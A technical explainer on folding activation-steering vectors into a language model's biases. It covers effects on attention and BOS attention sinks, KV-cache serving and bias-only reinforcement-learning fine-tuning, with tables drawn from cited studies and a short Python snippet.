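Attention to a token whose stream has a very large norm passes on little of the vector. This matters most for the BOS token, which often has both such a stream and a large share of the attention. Weighting each token's attention by $1/\rho_s$ gives a more accurate estimate.

The attention weights also change. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) shows that adding a constant to all queries redirects attention, while adding one to all keys has no effect. As with key biases, the second result doesn't hold exactly in Llama because it rotates the keys.

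When an edit reaches only some tokens, the key shift changes the attention weights even without rotation. Let $c$ be the amount by which the edit raises the attention scores of the edited tokens. Their share of the attention then changes from $a$ to

$$\frac{a\,e^{c}}{a\,e^{c} + 1 - a}.$$

With $a = 0.15$, the share rises to 0.32 if $c = 1$ and falls to 0.06 if $c = -1$, so a response-only edit could pass on twice as much as the simple estimate, or less than half as much.

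The estimate also covers only one layer. Later layers receive residual streams that earlier attention and MLP blocks have already changed, and those differences build up.

Even so, the value route may explain much of the behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, adding the vector to both prompt and answer tokens. Keeping all attention weights as they were without steering reduced the steering effect by only 8.8% on average, while doing the same with the value vectors reduced it by 64%. They tested only refusal, and other behaviours may depend more on where the model attends.

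### Experiments that compare token positions

In their Llama 2 experiments, Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the prompt, so their multipliers are of little help in choosing the strength of a folded bias.

The most direct evidence on strength comes from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026). The study applied mean-difference vectors at four sets of positions and recorded the lowest strength at which most answers began to break down into nonsense:

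| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B (first generation) | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |

Steering every token broke the models at a strength 17 to 27 times lower than steering the answer alone did. A strength of 20 is well below the limit for a response-only hook but would be far above the limit for a folded bias, which steers every token.

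The changed values alone probably can't explain so large a gap. For them to explain it, the answer tokens would have to receive less than about 6% of the attention, even if the vector in those tokens' own streams had no effect. That is possible because the answers were at most 32 tokens long, but redirected attention or an edited BOS token may also contribute. The short answers are also a limitation, because response-only steering has more time to cause damage in a long answer.

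#### Steering only the start of the answer

Zhu and Zhu asked whether it is necessary to steer the whole answer. Their method, prefix steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a fixed number of tokens, sometimes just one. They compared it with steering to the end of the answer in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks tested safety, positive sentiment and politeness, and two tested the format of the final answer to a math problem.

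Steering one or five tokens often kept most of the change in behaviour and did less damage to accuracy on other questions. It even changed the format of the final answer, which the model writes only after long reasoning. This could happen because the edited token stays in the cache, or because the first few words influence the rest. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhu and Zhu's comparison of short and continuous steering is coarse for added vectors, because they tried four strengths, each ten times the one before. Continuous steering might do better at a strength in between. Even their continuous steering skips all of the prompt except its last token, so a folded bias edits more tokens than any version they tested.

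#### Steering the prompt or the whole text

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, did include an edit that covers both prompt and answer. They trained vectors to bring a given topic into the model's answers, with separate vectors for each set of positions. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2. The concept score measures how well the topic appears, and the overall score also takes account of fluency and whether the answer addresses the request. These are the best results for Qwen2.5 32B:

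| Tokens steered | Concept score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| All prompt tokens | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Editing only the prompt was enough to introduce the topic, which again shows how much of an all-position edit's effect can come through the cache. Steering four tokens gave the best overall score, but the prompts averaged 13 tokens, so four was almost a third of the average prompt.

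With much longer prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token edit lost most of its effect in Gemma 2 2B. Its concept score was 0.33, compared with 1.18 for the all-position edit. This fits the attention-share formula, since four tokens probably receive a smaller share of attention in a long prompt. But in Qwen2.5 32B the two edits had almost the same concept score, about 1.02, so prompt length isn't the only factor.

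A vector trained for a few prompt tokens is a poor choice for folding. Bao and colleagues found that such vectors point in quite different directions from vectors trained for all positions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. Zhu and Zhu had more success reusing mean-difference vectors at new positions, after choosing a new strength. These vectors are computed from recorded activations and aren't fitted to a particular set of steered tokens.

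None of these studies compares an all-position edit with a response-only edit at strengths that change the behaviour equally. The breaking points suggest that folding needs a much lower strength, but they don't show whether the folded model would then be better or worse at everything else.

### Attention that moves away from the relevant text

Steering can also make a model overlook information in its prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) identifies one cause, which it calls attention rerouting. The paper found that a head usually concentrates on a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Adding a vector to the queries moved attention from these tokens to less relevant ones. One steered model wrote that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

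To test whether rerouting causes the damage, Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the query vector that move attention away from the important tokens. The original vector had cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.2% to 22.5%. With the corrected vector, accuracy was 66.6%. The score for corrigibility, one of the steered behaviours, fell only from 3.22 to 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 4. The corrected vector is still constant, so a query bias could store it if the hook adds it at every token before the rotation.

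It is less clear how much this explains the harm from steering the residual stream, which is what an `o_proj` or `down_proj` bias does. In the same experiments, adding vectors to the residual stream cut GSM8K accuracy to 14.0%. But such a vector changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once, and Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. The tests were also severe, because they steered every layer at a strength chosen only for its effect on the behaviour.

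Bao and colleagues examined attention under residual-stream steering in Gemma 2 2B, using one topic and the question "How can I make a cake?" With the all-position edit, three of the eight heads in the next layer attended mostly to the BOS token and almost not at all to the content of the question. The four-token edit left the attention pattern much closer to normal. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the rerouting account.

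These results may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that steering hardly depends on changes in attention. Their study measured how well the vector changed refusal, not how well the model did other tasks. The vector could change the behaviour mainly through the values and harm other abilities partly by redirecting attention. If so, some of the harm from a folded vector would be avoidable.

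### What to check before folding

When tuning the strength of an edit that applies to every token, the engineer should start well below the value that worked on answers alone. The test prompts should match real ones in system prompt and typical length, because both affect how much attention falls on each part of the text.

#### System prompts and retrieved documents

A folded model processes its instructions with the vector already added. A vector for cheerfulness, for instance, shifts the model's representation of a customer's complaint as well as the tone of its reply, so a summary of the complaint could be too mild.

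Long documents are worth testing separately because a short test can miss the harm steering does. Luo and colleagues hid facts in long texts and asked Llama 3.1 8B to find them while a vector steered it to put its answers in quotation marks. One method added the vector to the normalised input of each attention block, an edit that could be folded into the query, key and value biases. With 1,000 tokens of text, the steered model found 98.3% of the facts. With 16,000 tokens, it found 55.7%, while the unsteered model found 97.8%.

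Steering can also make a model worse at following instructions. When Luo and colleagues added vectors to the residual stream, the same model's score on IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions, fell from 26.2% to 14.5%. An engineer who relies on a system prompt to enforce rules should retest whether the folded model follows them.

#### Unrelated requests

The bias also acts on requests unrelated to the behaviour. Bao and colleagues gave models mathematics problems while steering them towards unrelated topics. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97.0% of the problems without steering, 78.2% with a four-token edit and 6.6% with an all-position edit. Strict marking explains some of the drop, since a model steered towards programming sometimes wrote correct code without stating the answer.

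Halving the strength of the all-position edit brought accuracy back to 82.0% but also made the steering easier to override. When the user's prompt told the model to avoid the topic, the overall steering score fell from 0.91 at full strength to 0.15 at half strength. The four-token edit scored 0.71 on the same prompts.

#### Cached prefixes

Many servers cache the keys and values of a shared prefix, such as a system prompt, and reuse them for every request that begins with it. The original and folded models can't share these entries. A vector in the `down_proj` bias of `layers[13]` changes the cached keys and values only in the layers after the first 14, which in Llama 3 8B means 18 of 32.

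A server that offers both models therefore needs two copies of the cache. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes up 128 kilobytes per token in 16-bit precision, so a system prompt of 2,000 tokens needs about 260 megabytes for each model. Each model also has to process the prompt once to fill its cache.

The engineer can't convert one cache into the other by adding a constant, because the change in each key and value depends on the token. Direct arithmetic on cached keys is also risky. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that it reduced output coherence to 27%, after which only the values were changed.

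If a shared cache identifies its entries only by their text, the folded model may load a prefix that the original model computed. The folded model would run normally, but without steering on that part of the prompt. Including the checkpoint's identity in the cache key prevents this.

### Switching the bias on after the prompt

An engineer who wants to store the vector as a bias but leave most of the prompt unsteered can keep the bias at zero until the last prompt token. Switching it on there lets it steer the first token of the answer too. The cached keys and values for the earlier tokens then match the original model's, so the two models can share a cached system prompt.

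For one request at a time, this adds little overhead because the software overwrites a few kilobytes once, and decoding then runs at normal speed. By comparison, Belitsky and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token with a steering hook and 10 without, on one H100 GPU.

Limiting the edit to prompts or answers is harder on a busy server, which often processes one user's prompt in the same batch as another user's answer, with the same bias applied to every token. The server would have to process prompts and answers separately, which can lower its throughput, or multiply the bias by 0 or 1 for each token. The second option is effectively a hook, though a fast one if the engineer compiles it into the model.

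Some large services already run prefill and decoding on separate machines and send the cache from one to the other. They could load the original model on the prefill machines and the folded model on the decoding machines, as long as the decoding machines also process the last prompt token. This follows from the algebra, since the two models' caches have the same shape.

The software also has to record the token where it turned the bias on. If it discards the cache mid-answer, it has to turn the bias on at that same token when rebuilding. In a longer conversation, the assistant's earlier answers become part of the next prompt. They keep the vector's effect if their cached entries survive, but lose it if the software recomputes them as ordinary prompt text. The same conversation could then continue differently depending on what was still in the cache. A bias that is always on avoids this problem.

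Switching also removes the main practical advantage of folding, which is that the checkpoint works as intended in standard software. Anyone who loads it without the switching code gets an edit at every position, probably at a strength that the engineer chose for answers alone.

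## What happens when the edit reaches the beginning-of-sequence token?

A folded bias steers every token, including the BOS token, which many steering hooks skip. In the middle layers of a model such as Llama 2 7B, steering the BOS token should make almost no difference, because its residual stream has more than a hundred times the norm of an ordinary token's. In the first few layers, the same vector could disturb the attention sink that heads throughout the model use. Both predictions come from measurements of unsteered models, since no published study seems to compare a folded bias with and without the BOS token. An engineer who doesn't want to rely on these predictions can restore the BOS token's original activations exactly.

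### Attention sinks and massive activations

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever the text is about. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give it at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

The beginning-of-sequence token usually has a few coordinates with enormous values, called massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the term for values above 100 that are also at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, they found such values in only two of the 4,096 coordinates. These averaged 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

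Massive activations form abruptly. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the output of the second layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the model and fade in the last few layers. From the third layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the massive activation came two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

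Normalisation connects the two. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a few coordinates dominate the residual stream, RMSNorm shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The normalised vector is then sparse and nearly the same for every text, so the token's key is nearly constant too. Heads whose queries line up with that key attend to the token by default.

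### A way for a head to do almost nothing

The softmax always hands out a total weight of 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. But it can attend to a token whose value vector is very short, and then it adds very little to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as a gate. Let $a$ be the share of attention on the BOS token, $V_0$ its value vector and $\bar V$ the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is

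$$a\,V_0 + (1-a)\,\bar V \;\approx\; (1-a)\,\bar V.$$

A head that gives BOS 95% of its attention therefore writes only about 5% of what it would write without the sink.

Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

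They argue that models need such a mechanism because repeated attention would otherwise blend the tokens together until they became hard to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further to other tokens when they removed BOS. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on text that always began with BOS. Removing it at test time raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

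There is some disagreement about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, cites evidence that the sink carries structured information that affects the output. In a text model, this can't be information about the prompt if BOS comes first, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens never update the first one (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). The BOS token can still hold a constant that later layers use.

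### How the first token becomes a sink

The backward-looking mask also makes the first position unusual. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value, while every later token's output is an average of several tokens' values. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the sixteenth token of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

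The BOS embedding also contributes to the attention sink. When Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to the sixteenth position in Llama 2 7B, it was a sink in 76% of heads, while the ordinary token now in first position was a sink in 92%.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that the importance of BOS depends on the layer and the model. From the third layer of Llama 3.1 8B onward, about 95% of heads had a first-position sink with or without BOS. Their averages imply that about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second had one with BOS, and practically none did without it, so the sink in those two layers depends on the BOS embedding. In Mistral 7B, the whole sink depends on it. Removing BOS reduced the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%, but the loss also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, so losing a sink is not always harmful.

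The MLP then amplifies the first token's unusual state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived an approximate formula for each affected coordinate $k$ of the MLP's output in Llama 2 7B:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n)_k \;\approx\; \lambda_k\,(s\cdot n)^2$$

Here $n$ is the normalised input, $\lambda_k$ is a very large number and $s$ is a trigger direction that all the affected coordinates nearly share. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$. 99.65% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary produced massive activations when placed in the first position.

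### A bias stored in a token

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by overwriting them in Llama 2 7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%. The model depends on these values, but they can stay the same for every text, so they work like a bias.

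The constant reaches other tokens through attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output into the part that comes from the sink tokens and the part that comes from all other tokens, and found that the sink part was almost identical for every token. Although the sink's value vector is short, it isn't zero, and most tokens attend to the sink with a large weight.

Editing the beginning-of-sequence token matters in a bias-free model such as Llama, where the attention sink supplies the constant that an `o_proj` bias could otherwise add. Missing biases can't fully explain massive activations, since GPT-2 has biases and still develops them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations disappeared when each attention head in a small GPT-2 had an extra learned key and value. Together, the key and value add a constant whose weight depends on the query, which an ordinary bias can't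 do.

Folding gives Llama an explicit constant in addition to the implicit one, and it also changes the token that stores the implicit one. The overwriting experiment suggests that small changes to that token are harmless. Its two massive values vary between texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, and removing this variation had no measurable effect. A steering vector of length 5 changes each coordinate by at most 5, which is far less than either standard deviation.

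### Folding after the massive activation has formed

Because of RMSNorm, a steering vector has less effect when the residual stream has a larger norm. Peng and colleagues derived the exact rule for small changes during training, and it applies equally to steering. Normalisation removes the part of the change that is parallel to the stream and divides the rest by the stream's root mean square.

The published values for Llama 2 7B are enough for an estimate. The two massive activations alone give the sink's stream a length of

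$$\sqrt{2557^2 + 1507^2} \approx 2968.$$

If an ordinary token's coordinates follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 0.2, its stream has a length of about 19. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the published values include more large coordinates than a bell curve would, so the table uses 20. It shows the effect of a steering vector of length 5 at right angles to both streams, leaving out the norm's learned scale:

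| | Ordinary token | BOS token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 20 | 2,968 |
| Root mean square | 0.31 | 46.4 |
| Change in direction | 14° | 0.1° |
| Length after normalisation | 64 | 64 |
| Change in the normalised vector | 15.6 | 0.11 |

The change that reaches the next block is about 145 times smaller for the BOS token than for an ordinary token. If the vector raises an ordinary token's attention score by 1, it raises the BOS token's score by about 0.007. For a head that gives BOS 80% of its attention, that 0.007 increase alone would raise the share to about 80.1%.

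The BOS token's value vector changes just as little. Suppose the edit shifts each ordinary token's value vector by one unit and a head gives 80% of its attention to BOS. The ordinary tokens then contribute 0.2 units to the shift in the head's output, and BOS contributes about 0.005. Leaving BOS unedited would therefore remove less than 3% of that shift.

#### A fixed sink among shifted tokens

Even if the BOS token barely changes, attention to it can change a lot because the edit shifts the keys of all the other tokens. If the other tokens' attention scores all rise by 1, a BOS token with 80% of the attention drops to 60%, and the head's output roughly doubles. If they all fall by 1, the BOS token's share rises to 92%, and the head's output falls by more than half. Steering also changes the queries, which can move the BOS token's share in either direction.

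This may be what happened in Bao and colleagues' cake example, where some heads shifted almost all their attention to BOS. If so, the cause lay in the other tokens, and lowering the strength or steering fewer tokens would have helped, but excluding BOS from the edit would not.

#### The released truthful Llama

We can also use these figures to predict what happens in the folded Inference-Time Intervention model. Its 14 edited layers start at `layers[6]`, well after the massive activation forms in `layers[1]`. If the chat model behaves like the base model, the biases should leave the BOS token's keys and values almost unchanged through most of the model. The last layer is an exception because, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the MLP in `layers[30]` cancels the massive activations. The final attention block therefore reads a BOS stream of ordinary norm, in which the accumulated biases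 are no longer negligible.

#### Where the estimate does not apply

Some models have sinks without such long streams. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation schemes. Adding a normalisation layer to each block's output, similar to Gemma's, cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but hardly changed the share of heads with a sink (46.0% and 44.7%). Normalisation protects the BOS token less when the massive activations are smaller. An engineer can check any model by running a few prompts and dividing the length of the BOS stream at the edited layer by that of a typical token.

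Newer attention designs can reduce the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes gates that let a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. A learned sink parameter is less reliable. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads after the developers added such a parameter.

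### Folding in the first few layers

Before the massive activation forms, the BOS stream is about as long as any other. A vector added there can change its direction by many degrees, just before the MLP that amplifies it. These are the layers where massive activations form, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues:

| Model | Layers | Massive activation forms in the MLP of | Earliest bias that acts afterwards |
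|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | `down_proj` in `layers[1]` |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | `down_proj` in `layers[3]` |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | `down_proj` in `layers[4]` |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | `down_proj` in `layers[6]` |

An `o_proj` bias in any of these layers acts before the MLP, which is still too early.

The amplifier formula suggests that the sink would survive a moderate disturbance. If the vector halves the BOS token's component along the trigger direction $s$, the massive activations fall to a quarter of their size. In Llama 2 7B, the stream would still have a length of about 740, which is 37 times that of an ordinary token. The affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they would shrink together and the normalised vector would barely change. A vector that removes most of the component along $s$ would be more serious, because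 no massive activation would form. The model would then be in much the same state as when Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero.

The edit could also turn some ordinary tokens into sinks, because a vector that points partly along $s$ pushes every token towards the trigger. A model can have massive activations at many positions at once. Kiya and colleagues found them at every position when they gave Llama 3.2 3B nothing but one repeated token.

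Small changes to the BOS token's key matter more than small changes to most other keys, because they affect the attention scores of every later token. If the vector raises the BOS token's score by $c$ and leaves the other scores unchanged, the output of a head that attends mostly to BOS shrinks to about $e^{-c}$ of its former size. For a head that gives BOS 95% of its attention, raising the score by 0.5 cuts the output by 38%, and lowering it by 0.5 increases the output by 60%. The second layer of Llama 3.1 8B seems especially sensitive, since nearly all its heads already attend to BOS before its MLP has produced the massive activation.

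The edit can also disrupt the value vector at BOS, $V_0$. A head attending to BOS writes little only because $V_0$ is short. If the edit shifts $V_0$ as much as any other value vector, a head that gives BOS 80% of its attention adds 80% of that shift to every later token, even when it would otherwise have added almost nothing.

### What existing tests show

Several studies vary which tokens they steer, but they don't separate BOS from the rest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives the option of steering all tokens or only the response. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers either randomly chosen tokens or a window at the start of the prompt, which includes the first token along with others. Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering begins at the last prompt token, so it never edits BOS.

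Turner and colleagues start their edits at the first token, and they report that starting at later positions gave stronger steering. This could be because the residual stream at the first token has a very large norm, or because later positions are closer to the text that the model generates.

*Model Whisper* shows that trained vectors at the start of the context can have a large influence. Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) put 20 of these vectors before the prompt and left the model unchanged. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 51.0% to 74.4% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell from 50.6% to 49.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors replace the first positions entirely, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a small shift to an existing BOS token.

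Steering tools differ in how they treat BOS. Neuronpedia's *Steering* documentation describes a checkbox that extends the edit to special tokens such as BOS and the marker that opens a turn. The steering-vectors Python library steers every token by default, and its *Advanced usage* documentation describes a `min_token_index` setting that skips the first ones. A strength found on Neuronpedia with the box unticked may not suit a folded bias, because the bias also applies to special tokens. In the middle layers, the turn markers probably contribute more to any mismatch than BOS does, unless they are attention sinks too.

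The missing experiment is simple and would compare perplexity, attention to BOS and the steered behaviour with the library's `min_token_index` set to 0 and to 1. At 0 the hook matches a folded bias, and at 1 it skips only BOS, so the comparison would isolate the effect of editing BOS. If the calculations above are right, the difference should be large only for vectors added before the massive activation forms.

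### Restoring the original BOS token exactly

The BOS token's state doesn't depend on the text that follows, so its keys and values are the same in every request. An engineer can compute them once with the original model, store them and load them into the folded model's KV cache before each request. The folded model then processes the prompt from the second position.

The result is exactly equivalent to a hook that steers every token except BOS, apart from rounding. Later tokens read the BOS token only through its keys and values, and these now match the original model's in every layer. All other tokens receive the vector in both cases. In `transformers`, the procedure takes a few lines:

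```python
bos = torch.tensor([[tokenizer.bos_token_id]], device=original.device)
with torch.no_grad():
    bos_cache = original(bos, use_cache=True).past_key_values

output = folded.generate(
    prompt_ids,                               # still begins with BOS
    past_key_values=copy.deepcopy(bos_cache)) # generation extends the copy
```

If the engineer has no copy of the original model, they can set the folded bias to zero for this one computation. They can then check the cache by repeating the logit test with a hook that skips the first token.

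Other work handles sink tokens separately. Streaming systems that discard old tokens lose accuracy when the first few leave the cache, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that keeping four of those first tokens in the cache restores accuracy. Barbero and colleagues also cite a quantization method called IntactKV, whose title includes the phrase "keeping pivot tokens intact".

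Some models, such as Qwen, don't add a BOS token. In a chat, their first token is usually a fixed template marker, and the same method works for it. If the first token varies, the original model has to process it for each request.

The drawback is that the serving software needs extra code to load the prefix, as it would to switch the bias on after the prompt. For a vector in the middle layers, the benefit is probably too small to justify the extra code.

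#### Why changing the BOS embedding does not work

It may seem simpler to subtract $v$ from the BOS token's embedding so that the bias adds it back later. But every block in between would read the altered embedding. If $e$ is the original embedding and $F_j(e)$ is what block $j$ writes to the BOS stream, the stream after the bias becomes

$$(e - v) + \sum_j F_j(e - v) + v \;=\; e + \sum_j F_j(e - v).$$

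The two copies of $v$ cancel, but each block has computed $F_j(e-v)$ instead of $F_j(e)$. The BOS token's keys and values in those layers also change, and the massive activation may not form. Subtracting $v$ could cause the problem it was meant to prevent, even for a middle-layer vector that would otherwise have been harmless.

If the steering vector is meant to be added at the embeddings, the engineer can add $v$ to every row of the embedding matrix except the BOS row. In a model with tied embeddings, the output then needs its own copy of the original matrix, because skipping the BOS row means the edit no longer shifts every logit equally.

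### Sinks at full stops and line breaks

A fixed BOS cache does not protect other attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, they found them at further punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that in early layers, delimiters attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

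These tokens should be about as insensitive to the vector as BOS once their massive activations have formed. An edit applied before then could prevent a sink from forming or create a new one. The tokens' states depend on the preceding text, so the engineer can't compute them once for all requests.

If the system prompt is fixed, the engineer can process the whole prompt with the original model and load the resulting cache, which protects any sinks inside it. In Llama 2 7B this would often be enough, because only the first full stop or line break becomes a sink and most system prompts contain one. But this leaves the system prompt unsteered, so the engineer has to retune the steering strength. The simplest way to protect sinks in the user's text is to fold the vector into a later layer, after the massive activations have formed.

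## Do biases trained in place work better than a vector folded afterwards?

A bias trained in place has one clear advantage over an extracted vector because it already acts on every token during training, so deployment doesn't expose it to new positions. On mathematics problems, trained biases often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning while adding only about 0.002% to a model's parameters. But the studies that found this did not test an extracted vector folded into the same model, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from training.

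### What training adapts to

Suppose every token at one layer shares a bias $b$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to token $t$'s residual stream just after the bias. By the chain rule, the gradient for the bias is

$$\nabla_b L = \sum_t g_t.$$

The sum includes terms for the BOS token, the system prompt and the user's question as well as the answer. The loss is usually computed only on the answer, but prompt tokens affect the answer through their cached keys and values, so their terms are generally not zero. If shifting the prompt in some direction makes answers worse, these terms push the bias away from that direction. Folding the trained vector into the bias changes nothing, because training already applied it at every position.

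A mean-difference vector has no such correction. It is computed by comparing activations at chosen tokens, often in the answer, without accounting for the effect of adding it to the tokens of a system prompt. Retuning the strength while steering every token helps, but it changes only the vector's length, not its direction.

Training adapts a bias only to the kinds of prompt in the training data. A bias trained on short mathematics questions, for example, hasn't adapted to a long system prompt. Similarly, folding a vector that was trained at only a few positions still applies it to unfamiliar tokens.

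Ben Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg introduced bias-only fine-tuning in 2021 under the name BitFit and used it on masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Sinii and colleagues note that BitFit often matched full fine-tuning on language tasks, but that such small adaptations sometimes did worse on tasks that required a lot of generalisation. Their own method trains even fewer parameters, only one vector per layer.

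### Reinforcement learning with one vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, the model samples several solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it gives the correct answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is its reward minus the average for that problem:

$$a_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training changes only the vectors, making solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

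Sinii and colleagues compared this with the same reinforcement learning applied to all of the model's weights. The table shows mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
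| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The vectors came within a point of full tuning in every model except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where they achieved about 70% of the gain from full tuning. Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from learning the answer format, especially for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which started near zero. Learning the format doesn't explain why the vectors did as well as full tuning, since both were trained with the same reward.

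The 14B model has about 245,000 trained parameters, compared with 14.7 billion in full tuning. This cut the optimizer's memory from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. Over 314 training steps, it also cut the time spent copying updated parameters to the software that generates solutions from 52 minutes to 34 seconds. The model still has to generate and score all the solutions, so total training time falls by much less.

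The paper describes the vectors as biases in the MLPs. The published code instead adds them to the output of the whole layer, which has the same effect in these Qwen and Llama models.

### Where a constant falls short

A constant can't give different tokens different corrections. To see whether this matters, Sinii and colleagues replaced each vector with a LoRA adapter on the down projection, so the amount added depended on the MLP's inner activations. They trained the models on GSM8K and tested them on other problems from it:

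| Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LoRA closed most of the 6.6-point gap between the vectors and full tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained and tested on the harder MATH problems, LoRA was still 3.1 points behind full tuning, so the results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that LoRA always closes the remaining gap.

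In the 1.5B models, a rank-4 adapter also has about 27 times as many trained parameters as a vector, so its advantage may come partly from its size.

Training more parameters did not always improve accuracy. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 51.4% on MATH with vectors and 44.5% with full tuning. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters acted as regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

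### What the trained vectors do

Training a vector in just one layer can achieve most of the gain from training vectors in every layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector in one layer at a time. The best single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for vectors in every layer and 14.3% without training. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a vector in layer 9 (counting from zero) reached 24.7%, compared with 25.8% for vectors in every layer and 11.7% without training. The untrained scores are lower than in the earlier table because here the models sampled their answers instead of always taking the most likely token.

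#### A last-layer vector that mostly changes the first word

A vector added after the last layer acts almost directly on the next-token probabilities. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained last-layer vector pointed most strongly towards the token "To", and it raised that token's probability mainly at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

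A constant vector can have such a local effect because raising a token's logit barely changes its probability if the token is already very unlikely. If the vector raises one token's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, a probability of 20% rises to 65%, but a probability of 0.01% rises only to about 0.07%. "To" is a plausible first word of a solution but rarely a plausible next word halfway through, so the same vector has a large effect at the start and almost none at most other positions.

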